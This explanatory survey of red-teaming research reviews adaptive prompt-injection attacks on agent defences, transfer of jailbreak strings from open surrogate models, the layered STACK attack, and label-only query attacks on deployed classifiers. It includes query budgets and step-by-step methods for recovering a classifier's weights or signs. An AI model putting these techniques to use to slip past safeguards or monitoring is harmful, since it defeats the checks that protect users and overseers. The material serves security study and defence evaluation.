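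| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities and a harm score | 100% | – |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities | 100% | Low or near zero, claimed |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Search, human | Agent's output | 96% | 2%, claimed |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search, human | Agent's output, detector's score and flag | 90% | 15%, re-measured |
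| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search, human | Agent's output, detector's score and flag | 94% | 26%, re-measured |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search, human | Agent's output, detector's score and flag | 71% | 0%, re-measured |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search, human | Agent's output, detector's score and flag | 90% | 28%, re-measured |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities, including those for the hidden key | Over 80% | Near zero, claimed |
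| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | Search, human | Agent's output | 89% | 0%, re-measured |

Developers of most of the twelve defences first reported attack success rates near zero. In the last column, "claimed" marks the developers' figures, and "re-measured" marks what Nasr and colleagues got when they ran a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks for testing agents. That attack doesn't apply to the two jailbreak defences. The success rates for the seven defences with re-measured figures come from the search attack with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as for a model with no defence.

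Nasr and colleagues tried gradients only on RPO, where reinforcement learning did slightly better without them. Each of the twelve defences therefore fell to at least one attack that computed no gradient. Gradients might still have helped against the other eleven, since the researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable on text and didn't run them there.

The attacks needed feedback. The reinforcement-learning attacks scored each attempt partly by the probability the model assigned to the words the attacker wanted, which a chatbot's users don't usually see. Against the four detectors, the search attack received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. Only four defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MetaSecAlign and MELON) fell to an automated attack that used no feedback except the agent's behaviour.

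Nasr and colleagues had to create their own score to guide the attack. They explain that if attackers can see only whether an attempt succeeded, they can't measure progress, and the search becomes close to random guessing. They therefore had another language model read the agent's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. An agent that ignores an injection still writes something for the grader to read, but a safeguard that returns the same refusal every time gives the grader much less information.

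The search was allowed 800 queries per scenario, but when it succeeded, the median number needed for a first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the number of queries typically needed. Success also depended heavily on the underlying model. With no added defence, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against GPT-5 Mini in 75%. Spotlighting lowered the success rate against GPT-5 Mini to 47% but barely changed the rate against Gemini.

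The detectors that offered some resistance also made models less useful. With the Protect AI detector switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Tuning the detector to interfere less would probably also make it easier to fool. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

### Crowds, individuals and automated search

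The crowd that beat every defence in the competition worked on 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. They had no access to the model's weights and didn't know which challenges included a defence. They typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and tried again.

A crowd of people and an automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The crowd did better partly because many people worked on each scenario independently, while the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

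A company that counts failed attempts would learn more from the success rate per submission. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. Each success therefore took about 28 times as many submissions with the defence, even though the paper counts MELON as broken. No other defence reduced the success rate by a similar factor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often against Spotlighting (43.7%) than against the undefended agent (28.8%).

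For a few pairings of model and defence, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%. If people beat those challenges too, they needed more than 2,000 submissions for each success. That is feasible for a crowd that faces no penalty for failed attempts, but much harder for a user whose account the company may close after a few dozen attempts.

### What knowledge of the defence adds

With MELON, what an attacker gains from knowing the design can be separated from what they gain from having the weights. *MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs the agent twice. In the second run, a neutral task replaces the user's request, but the agent still sees the same outside text. MELON reports an attack if an action in the normal run closely matches one in the second run, because the outside text probably caused it.

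Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without using any information about MELON's design. By chance, some of its attempts triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. That knowledge removed about four-fifths of the failures, but the attack usually succeeded without it. The information came from a public paper, so an outsider could have had it too.

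Design knowledge may help a weaker attacker more. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used AI coding assistants to read the code of MELON, Data Sentinel and a third defence, DRIFT, and write attacks. This raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Nasr and colleagues also gave their reinforcement-learning attackers the methods section of each defence's paper, so their success rates are for informed attackers. Nobody knows how much lower those rates would be for attackers who had to guess at the design.

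More unusual kinds of access can reveal weaknesses that a standard white-box test misses. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) examined StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. The reported success rates of GCG, the standard gradient attack on language models, were low or near zero against both. GCG starts from a meaningless string and improves it step by step, but against a well-defended model it often fails to find a useful direction.

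Yang and colleagues improved GCG by giving it a better starting point. A developer training a defence into a model can save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and the early ones are still easy to attack. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, attacks an early checkpoint first, uses the result as the starting point for attacking the next, and continues up to the finished model. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. On one SecAlign model, ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used helped only slightly, so most of Checkpoint-GCG's advantage came from its starting point.

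Outsiders almost never have a company's checkpoints. But Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the undefended and defended weights can imitate them. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the defended ones, then

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁

gives a series of models between the two as t goes from 0 to 1. With 51 such models, the attack succeeded in 90% of 20 test cases. The attacker still needs both sets of weights, which rules out a user of a closed product. The goal was also easy, since in the main tests the model only had to begin its answer with a particular word.

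After Yang and colleagues first released the results of their audit, Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ with reinforcement learning and MetaSecAlign with search. Neither attack used gradients. For this family of defences, the white-box break was an early warning of black-box ones. But this is only one family, and the StruQ attack still relied on output probabilities.

Gradients can still be decisive when a defence reads the model's internal states. JBShield, a jailbreak defence, raises an alarm only when it detects two signals in those states, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a gradient attack designed around this rule avoided the alarm by pushing the harmful-content signal below its threshold, even though the jailbreak signal stayed on in every attack text it produced. A user without the weights can't see either signal, and the experiment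 doesn't show how long such a user would need to find the same weakness by trial and error.

### What these attackers had and users lack

Nasr and colleagues' attackers differed from users of a deployed system in several ways besides the scores they received. They had plenty of computing power. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest allowance for reasoning, and the reinforcement-learning attack made 32 runs of five attempts for each test case while retraining the attacking model. None of the automated attacks had to avoid attention, because no one was watching the accounts. The researchers also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company puts several layers in front of its model. They report that their attacks also bypassed combinations of detectors, but these were all of the same general kind.

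Other teams have had less success with similar methods, which suggests that the attacker's resources and skill matter a lot. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences with six black-box attacks, including a search that used Nasr and colleagues' default settings. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best adaptive attack on each target succeeded 41.8% of the time on average. This was nearly twice the 21.7% for the best fixed attack, but far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues reported for most defences. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the same kind of search reached success rates of 40% and 35% on two small open models.

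A defence may also look strong against one black-box attack and weak against another with the same access. *PISmith* (2026) tested a smaller version of MetaSecAlign and found that three search-based attacks succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time. An existing reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 48% of the time with one attempt and 70% with ten. PISmith's own reinforcement-learning attack did better and used fewer queries to the target than the search-based attacks.

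The attacker's budget also affects the result, even when the kind of access stays the same. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by another copy of the same model. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

### Developers' own claims and newer defences

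*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against its defence, and that the defence was more robust than SecAlign against an adaptive gradient attack. The paper describes the work as an initial step towards secure agents, not as a solution to prompt injection. David Wagner, a co-author, had helped to break the image defences in 2017 and 2018.

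Meta, which makes PromptGuard, has advised developers to limit what an agent can do on its own until research makes prompt injection easier to detect reliably. Meta was not responding directly to Nasr and colleagues, but it assumes that some attacks will get past the detector.

Developers can overstate a defence's robustness when an attack on it fails. *RAISED* (2026) tested its new defence against PISmith, and for most combinations of model and defence the attack never earned any reward. The paper reports that the attack had received no signal to learn from, and that a failed run isn't evidence of robustness. The problem resembles gradient masking, except that the attack lacks a reward rather than a gradient.

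RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, has so far done better. It trains the model to check before each action whether that action follows from the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two target models were 2.9% and 3.8%. But RETA's developers ran these tests themselves, using only small models and automated attacks. MELON and MetaSecAlign also looked strong until other people attacked them, so RETA's results should carry limited weight until an independent team has tried to break it, preferably with human attackers.

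One simpler defence, ordinary program code that checks each answer before the user sees it, has survived a long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but the code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than blocking harmful help, because the developer knows in advance exactly which secrets to look for. Instructions for making a weapon can be worded in any number of ways, so a company has to rely on a trained classifier to recognise them.

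## Whether attacks built on one model work on another

The automated attacks on language-model defences needed scores or other feedback that a deployed safeguard usually doesn't return. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets this feedback from a surrogate, a different model that they control, and then uses the finished attack on the target. The surrogate is often an open model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

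Transfer matters because the attacker can search for a working attack offline. Each query to a surrogate model takes only computing time, and the company that runs the target sees nothing until the finished attempt arrives.

Attacks often transfer between image classifiers. Strings optimised against language models transfer unevenly, and in recent experiments they mostly transferred badly. Ideas for attacks seem to transfer better because people can reword them, but the attacker then has to test the new wordings on the target.

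### Why an attack can transfer

Take again the classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and offset −3, which gives the input (2, 1, 1) a score of 2 and flags it. The attacker can't see w but has trained a surrogate with weights v on similar data. The best change against the surrogate is δ = −ε · sign(v), where ε is the most that each value may move. On the target, this change alters the score by

w·δ = −ε(A − D),

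where A is the sum of |wᵢ| over the values for which w and v have the same sign, and D is the sum over the rest.

Only the signs of the surrogate's weights v matter. A surrogate with weights (1, −3, 1) is a poor copy of the target, but all its signs are right, so A = 5 and D = 0. The attacker succeeds with ε = 0.4, the same as if they knew w. With weights (1, 1, 1), the second sign is wrong, so the score falls by only 3ε and the attacker needs an ε of about 0.67. With weights (−1, −1, −1), two signs are wrong and the attack raises the target's score.

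Images have far more values, which helps the attacker. Suppose there are 10,000 values, each target weight has size 0.01, and the surrogate has a share p of the signs right. If the attacker changes each value by ε, the score falls by 100ε(2p − 1). When p = 1, a change of 0.02 per value lowers the score by 2. When p = 0.75, the same drop takes a change of 0.04, which is still hard to see in a picture. If the surrogate's signs are random, the score does not change on average. A surrogate that partly resembles the target is therefore enough if the attacker can make a somewhat larger change. Text has no simple equivalent of doubling the size of a change.

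Two models trained by different people may resemble each other because they learned from similar data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training pictures very slightly so that one network classified each as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the pictures to match. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Other networks are likely to learn the same patterns, so an attack that manipulates them can fool those networks too.

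Other researchers have instead stressed how complex the models are and how closely their gradients agree, as Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. All of that work concerned images, so Ball and colleagues looked for properties associated with transfer in language models.

The analysis starts from a model's refusal direction. To find it, a researcher feeds the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less. Suppose a model has just two activations and its refusal direction is r = (1, 0). A harmful request produces the activations a = (3, 1), so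 a·r = 3. With an attack string attached, the same request produces a = (1, 2), so a·r = 1. The string has moved the activations 2 units away from refusal along r and 1 unit at right angles to it.

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 attack strings on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. A string was more likely to work on another question if that question on its own activated the refusal direction only weakly, and if the string pushed the model's activations strongly away from refusal. Shifting the activations perpendicular to the refusal direction also helped, but less, and by an amount that varied with the model. Similarity in meaning between the two questions mattered surprisingly little, explaining less than 5% of the variation in success on each model. Some strings failed on the question the researchers had built them for but worked on others.

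Attack strings built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than strings built on Qwen worked on Llama. If this pattern holds generally, it helps companies whose models resist attacks better than the open models attackers practise on. But one pair of small models is weak evidence, and neither model was protected by separate classifiers.

### From image services to chatbots

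Transfer attacks earned their early reputation against commercial image services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They could see only the label that each service gave to an image. They trained a surrogate model on those labels, altered images to fool it, and sent the altered images to the service. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The task was easy, however, because the models only had to recognise handwritten digits and each surrogate had learned from its target's own answers.

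In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on cloud companies' commercial image-recognition products and found that several rules of thumb from the laboratory failed. Simpler surrogates didn't reliably produce better attacks, and no one network design was the best surrogate for every service. They also found that "model similarity", the usual explanation for transfer, was not well defined in this setting. An attacker therefore can't choose the most similar surrogate in advance, and may have to find a good one by trying attacks on the target.

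Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended transfer attacks to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. They optimised strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, added them to harmful requests, and sent the results to closed products. They tried several strings on each request, and at least one worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT and was therefore partly a copy of the target.

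People still cite results of this kind as a present danger. CyberScoop's page for the September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems". The guest was Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI. The page names no study and gives no figures. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper, which fits the description, so the claim may refer to chatbots that are now three years old.

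Newer attacks do much better on the model the attacker holds, but they haven't improved as much on closed ones. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, report success on 100% of requests against three open models. They then optimised a single string on Vicuna and tried it on four closed models, where it worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash.

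| Attack | Surrogate | Success on closed targets |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, any of several strings, 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 86.6%, PaLM 2 66.0%, Claude 1 47.9%, GPT-4 46.9%, Claude 2 2.1% |
| GCG, strings from one surrogate, 2023 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 34.3%, GPT-4 34.5%, PaLM 2 31.7%, Claude 1 2.6%, Claude 2 0% |
| GCG, one string, rerun in 2026 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo 30%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 4%, GPT-4 Turbo 0%, Gemini 2 Flash 0% |
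| TAO-Attack, one string, 2026 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
| Attack designed for transfer, 2026 | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 14%, GPT-4.1 Mini 11% |

When Xu and colleagues reran GCG, it succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-3.5, far below the well-known 86.6% from 2023. The rerun is close to the 34.3% that GCG reached in 2023 with Vicuna as the only surrogate. Much of the 86.6% came from using more surrogates and more attack strings. On the GPT-4 family, the success rate fell from 34.5% to zero in the rerun, but the model and the set of requests had also changed.

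The last row of the table comes from *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Across three surrogates and three closed targets, strings built on undefended open models succeeded between 1% and 22% of the time. Neither paper tested a current frontier system. GPT-4.1 Mini, the newest closed target in the table, dates from 2025, and the researchers queried the models without the layers of classifiers that now surround the most capable products.

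Trying more strings may not make up for a low success rate, because strings for the same target tend to fail together. If each string had an independent 5% chance of working on a given request, at least one of 50 would work with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But in 2023, the strings from Vicuna and Guanaco had a success rate of 1.8% on Claude 2, and counting a success for any of several strings raised this only to 2.1%. On GPT-3.5, where transfer already worked much better, the same step raised the rate from 47.4% to 86.6%. Each extra string is also another query that the company may flag.

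### Failures between open models

An attack can fail on a closed product for many reasons, including a hidden filter, and experiments between open models rule most of them out. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy tested optimised strings across 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Results depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model to refuse. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were very hard to jailbreak, even with a string optimised directly on them. Models trained only to imitate example answers refused many harmful requests, but optimised strings jailbroke them easily. A high transfer rate may therefore be due more to a weak target than to a strong attack.

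Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had even less success with images. Some language models also accept images, and an attacker with the weights can optimise an image until the model answers harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports experiments with more than 40 open models. The images jailbroke the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared the component that processes images or the one that writes text. Transfer partly worked only between near-identical models, such as two training stages of one model or two models with the same starting point and slightly different training data. When the researchers attacked larger groups of models that closely resembled a particular target, transfer to that target improved considerably.

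This result is puzzling given the history of image classifiers, since an attacker can smoothly change thousands of values in a picture. The attacker's goal may explain part of the difference. Fooling a classifier requires pushing one score past a threshold, while a jailbreak has to steer a long answer, which two models can represent differently.

Attack strings built on one model can fail even on a slightly modified version of it. In TrapSuffix, Du and colleagues propose a defence that trains a small set of extra weights, about 16 megabytes, on top of an existing model. The training plants certain rare tokens as traps, so that a program searching for an attack string either gets stuck or produces a string containing the traps, which the company can recognise. An attack designed for transfer succeeded on 89% of requests against the undefended Qwen 2.5, 81% against Vicuna and 38% against Llama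 3. When the researchers tried strings from each original model on its defended version, none succeeded.

Du and colleagues' scoring rule could affect that zero, because they don't count a jailbreak as a success if the string contains the traps. In their direct tests of the defence, the transfer-oriented attack produced 91 real jailbreaks, and all 91 counted as failures for this reason. The rule probably explains little of the zero for strings from the original models, because the paper marks those strings as untraceable. The training is a better explanation, because the researchers designed it to defeat this kind of string. The experiment shows that a company can cheaply make its product differ from an open model in ways that stop known strings, but not that ordinary further training would do the same.

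Two models may still have something in common when a string built on one fails on the other. In Checkpoint-GCG, strings from earlier versions of a model were useful starting points for a new search. But someone who sends a finished string to a closed product can't continue the search there without feedback.

### One pipeline, with and without queries

Most comparisons between transfer attacks and other attacks involve different targets, requests and judges. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. The team came mainly from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built an open imitation of the layered systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use and attacked it in three ways.

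The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, an open model already trained to refuse some requests. For both the input and output classifiers, the researchers used copies of Google's small open model Gemma 2, prompted with instructions and a few examples. This simple set-up stopped attacks better than several open models trained specifically as safeguards. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests with no plausible innocent reading. An attack counted as a success only if another language model gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score, so vague or useless answers counted as failures.

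The best ordinary attack, PAP, rewords a request using persuasion techniques and doesn't adapt to the target. It never succeeded, even with 40 rewordings of each request. The researchers then developed STACK, which finds a weakness in each layer separately and combines the results in one query. In the transfer version, they searched for strings using the exact scores from Qwen3-based classifiers in a surrogate pipeline, then used those strings on the Gemma 2 pipeline. In the other version, they searched by querying the target pipeline directly.

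| | Ordinary attack | Transfer | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the surrogate | None | The classifiers' scores | None |
| Feedback from the target during the search | None | Separate checks on each classifier, to choose among finished strings | Accepted or refused, and which layer refused |
| Computing time for the search, on H100 chips | None | 15 hours | 507 hours |
| Success on ClearHarm | 0% | 33% | 71%, the best of four runs |

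The transfer attack succeeded on 33% of requests, so transfer can beat a pipeline that stops every ordinary attack, even when the surrogate comes from a different family of models and follows much simpler instructions. The search also took few resources. The team notes that the transfer attack would be harder to catch through monitoring, since it sends the target only 40 rewordings. But it failed on about two-thirds of requests, and the attacker who could query the target succeeded more than twice as often.

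The transfer figure is somewhat too high for an attacker with no access, because McKenzie and colleagues saved time by testing strings on each of the target's classifiers separately and choosing the best. An outsider would have to test pairs of strings, one for each classifier, on the whole pipeline. Ten candidates for each classifier would make a hundred pairs, and in a deployed system each test might be flagged.

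The test also favoured the defence because McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in their trial on live traffic. If the researchers had tuned their pipeline to refuse so few requests, more attacks would probably have got through. But a company has better classifiers than a small general-purpose model with a page of instructions.

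The output classifier checked only finished answers. A streaming classifier, which checks an answer as the model generates it, would process the harmful part before any string that comes later. The researchers failed to transfer a string that would work at the beginning of an answer. They say their transfer attack would be ineffective against streaming classifiers, so the 33% figure is not an estimate for a product like Claude.

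The attacker who could query the system also had an advantage, because they could tell which layer had refused. According to the paper, the interface to Claude Opus 4 disclosed this directly, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 from other clues. In the conference version of *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) describe the case in which an attacker can't tell the layers apart as "probably unrealistic". They suggest making all refusals look alike and running every check even after one has refused, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer refused. These measures would weaken the query-based attack but not the search on a surrogate. To hinder transfer, they advise companies not to publish their classifiers or closely related models, and to train the classifiers on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

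### Strings and ideas

An optimised string works only if the target responds to those exact tokens much as the surrogate did. The attacker often can't tell why the string works, so if it fails, the only obvious way to repair it is to search again. By contrast, a person who knows a general approach, such as presenting a request as part of a story, can word it in many ways and change it after each refusal. The approach relies on something many models share, such as a tendency to help with fiction.

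STACK used optimised strings to get past the classifiers and PAP's persuasion to get past the model behind them. The persuasion techniques needed no surrogate, because McKenzie and colleagues applied them to the target unchanged. On their own, ordinary attacks had got harmful answers out of every pipeline that used an existing open safeguard model. PAP's success rate fell to zero only against pipelines with the researchers' own prompted classifiers, and only on requests with no innocent reading. PAP still worked on a broader set of harmful requests, where persuasion could make a request look legitimate.

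FAR.AI's tests of commercial systems in July 2026 support the view that attack ideas carry over between models, but only to some products. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the organisation collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

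Randomly combining published ideas was enough alone to find 63 jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, so the ideas were useful there even without expert judgement. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. On the two models that resisted, the search cost more than $14,200 and found nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a minimum standard for safeguards based entirely on defences that other developers already run in production. Companies can read about jailbreaks as easily as attackers can, and careful companies have trained their classifiers to catch well-known techniques.

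FAR.AI attacked each model directly and did not measure how often a particular jailbreak for Grok also worked on Gemini, so this was not strictly a transfer test. The results do show that a shared set of techniques is enough to break some products.

The evidence therefore supports the transfer of attack ideas more strongly than the transfer of strings. A string that transfers is dangerous to a company because it can succeed on the first try, before there is anything for monitoring to detect. Ideas usually need rewording, and the attacker has to send each new wording to the target, where a classifier may flag it. An attacker who relies on ideas loses much of the advantage of searching offline, although practising on an open model can still weed out the worst attempts.

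### A defence against public surrogates

Most defences aim to stop an attacker who has the model's weights, even when the likely attacker has only a public model. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to stop attacks transferred from public models. They argue that white-box access is an unrealistic assumption for most deployed classifiers and that these transfer attacks will become the usual threat.

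PubDef is a defense based on a game in which the attacker chooses a public model and an attack method, and the defender chooses how to train the target. It trains the target on attacks built against a few public models, chosen to represent the rest. The tests covered 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, PubDef classified 62% of images correctly under the strongest of these attacks. The best model with ordinary adversarial training, which prepares for a white-box attacker, got 36% right. On unaltered images, PubDef's accuracy was 78%, compared with 80% for an undefended model.

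A defense tuned to block attacks built on a public surrogate gives weaker protection against other attackers. In the linear classifier example, suppose the defender can change the target's weights from (2, −1, 2) to (2, 1, 2) without losing much accuracy. An attack built on the public surrogate (1, −3, 1) now lowers the score by only 3ε instead of 5ε, because the second weight no longer has the same sign in both models. But an attacker who reads the new weights can still lower the score by 5ε, as much as before the change.

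A defence like PubDef would probably fail a white-box test, but that result would be misleading about attackers who have only public models. PubDef has been tested only on image classifiers, so it doesn't show that a company could get the same trade-off for a chatbot, although the advice to train classifiers on private data rests on similar reasoning. The protection also holds only while attackers have nothing closer to the target than a public model, and some can train a closer surrogate on the target's own answers.

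## What an attacker can find with queries alone

An attacker whose surrogate is too different from the target has to experiment on the target itself. This can work even against the classifiers around the best-guarded chatbots, and when each query returns only "flagged" or "not flagged". But it takes many more tries than it would with access to the weights. The main test on deployed systems used hundreds of thousands of queries, sent from accounts that were exempt from bans.

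### Counting queries on a linear classifier

If the earlier linear classifier has 1,000 input values instead of three, an attacker who has the weights computes the best change, δ = −ε · sign(w), in one step and without queries.

With score feedback, the attacker can recover w by finite differences, which means changing one value at a time and noting how far the score moves. Raising value i by a small amount h changes the score by hwᵢ, so

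wᵢ = (f(x with value i raised by h) − f(x)) / h.

This takes one query for x and one for each value, or 1,001 in all. In the three-value example with weights (2, −1, 2) and offset −3, the input (2, 1, 1) scores 2. Raising each value in turn by 0.1 gives scores of 2.2, 1.9 and 2.2, so four queries are enough to find all three weights.

With label-only feedback, a small change to one value usually leaves the input flagged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. But the attacker can measure how far each value has to move before the flag disappears. If that distance is tᵢ, then f(x) + tᵢwᵢ = 0, so wᵢ = −f(x)/tᵢ. The attacker doesn't know f(x), but it is the same for every value, so the distances give all the weights up to a common factor. In the example, the distances are −1, 2 and −1, so −1/tᵢ gives (1, −0.5, 1), which is half of w and points in the same direction.

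A binary search finds each distance by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Ten steps shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, so 1,000 values take about 10,000 queries. This works best from a starting point close to the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs, because farther away a single value may have to change a lot. If every weight has size 0.01 and the score is 2, for example, one value would have to move by 200 to remove the flag. Given any input that passes, the attacker can find a point just on the flagged side with about a dozen steps of binary search along the line between that input and x.

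An attacker at that point can also save queries by finding only the signs of the weights. When the limit is on how far each value may move, the best change depends only on those signs. The attacker raises one value slightly and checks whether the flag disappears. If it does, the weight is negative, and if it doesn't, the weight is positive or too small to matter. This takes one query per value instead of ten.

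An attacker who accepts a larger change to the input needs even fewer queries. The attacker can change all 1,000 values at once by random amounts, check whether the result is flagged, and repeat. Reversing the sign of the changes that left the input flagged, then averaging all the changes, gives a rough estimate of the direction that lowers the score fastest.

| Feedback | Queries | What the attacker gets |
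|---|---|---|
| None needed, since the attacker has the weights | 0 | The best change |
| Score | 1,001 | All the weights |
| Label only, binary search on each value | About 10,000 | All the weights, up to a common factor |
| Label only, one small change to each value | About 1,000 | The signs of the weights |
| Label only, 1,000 random changes | About 1,000 | A direction that needs a change about 1.6 times as long as the best one |
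| Label only, 100 random changes | About 100 | A direction that needs a change about four times as long as the best one |

### Why real models take more

In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, so an attacker has to estimate it again at each step. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* ran for at least 100 steps. At 1,001 queries per gradient, 100 steps would take about 100,000 score queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 100 steps on it would take about 15 million.

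Later attacks on image classifiers avoided most of these queries by not measuring each value separately. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the Boundary Attack of 2018. The attack starts from a picture that already fools the classifier, then moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that still fool the classifier. Other attacks estimate a direction from random changes near the boundary, much as in the linear example. In the comparison by Grosse and colleagues, eight of eleven published black-box attacks needed only 100 to 1,000 queries. Davies and colleagues add that attacks using only the target's decisions typically do better than attacks that rely on transfer alone.

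Text lacks two things that make these savings possible, small steps and a picture to move closer to, so the attacker has no simple measure of progress. A string of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million versions that differ from it in one token. If the request is plainly harmful, the classifier may flag nearly all of them, including those that bring the text closer to passing. Nasr and colleagues were able to grade the agent's output instead, but an attacker can't do that when a classifier returns the same refusal every time.

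### The UK test on deployed classifiers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 that it had found a way around this problem. Davies and colleagues had attacked the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse, and GPT-5's input classifier for the same purpose, both as they stood in November 2025. Their program received one bit of feedback per query, flagged or not flagged, with no scores or gradients. It did not start from a known attack on the classifier. STACK's query-based attackers, by comparison, could also tell which layer had refused.

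The researchers then asked each system harmful biology questions that they had not used in the search. They scored the answers against a list of the technical details that a useful answer would contain.

| | Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to build the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
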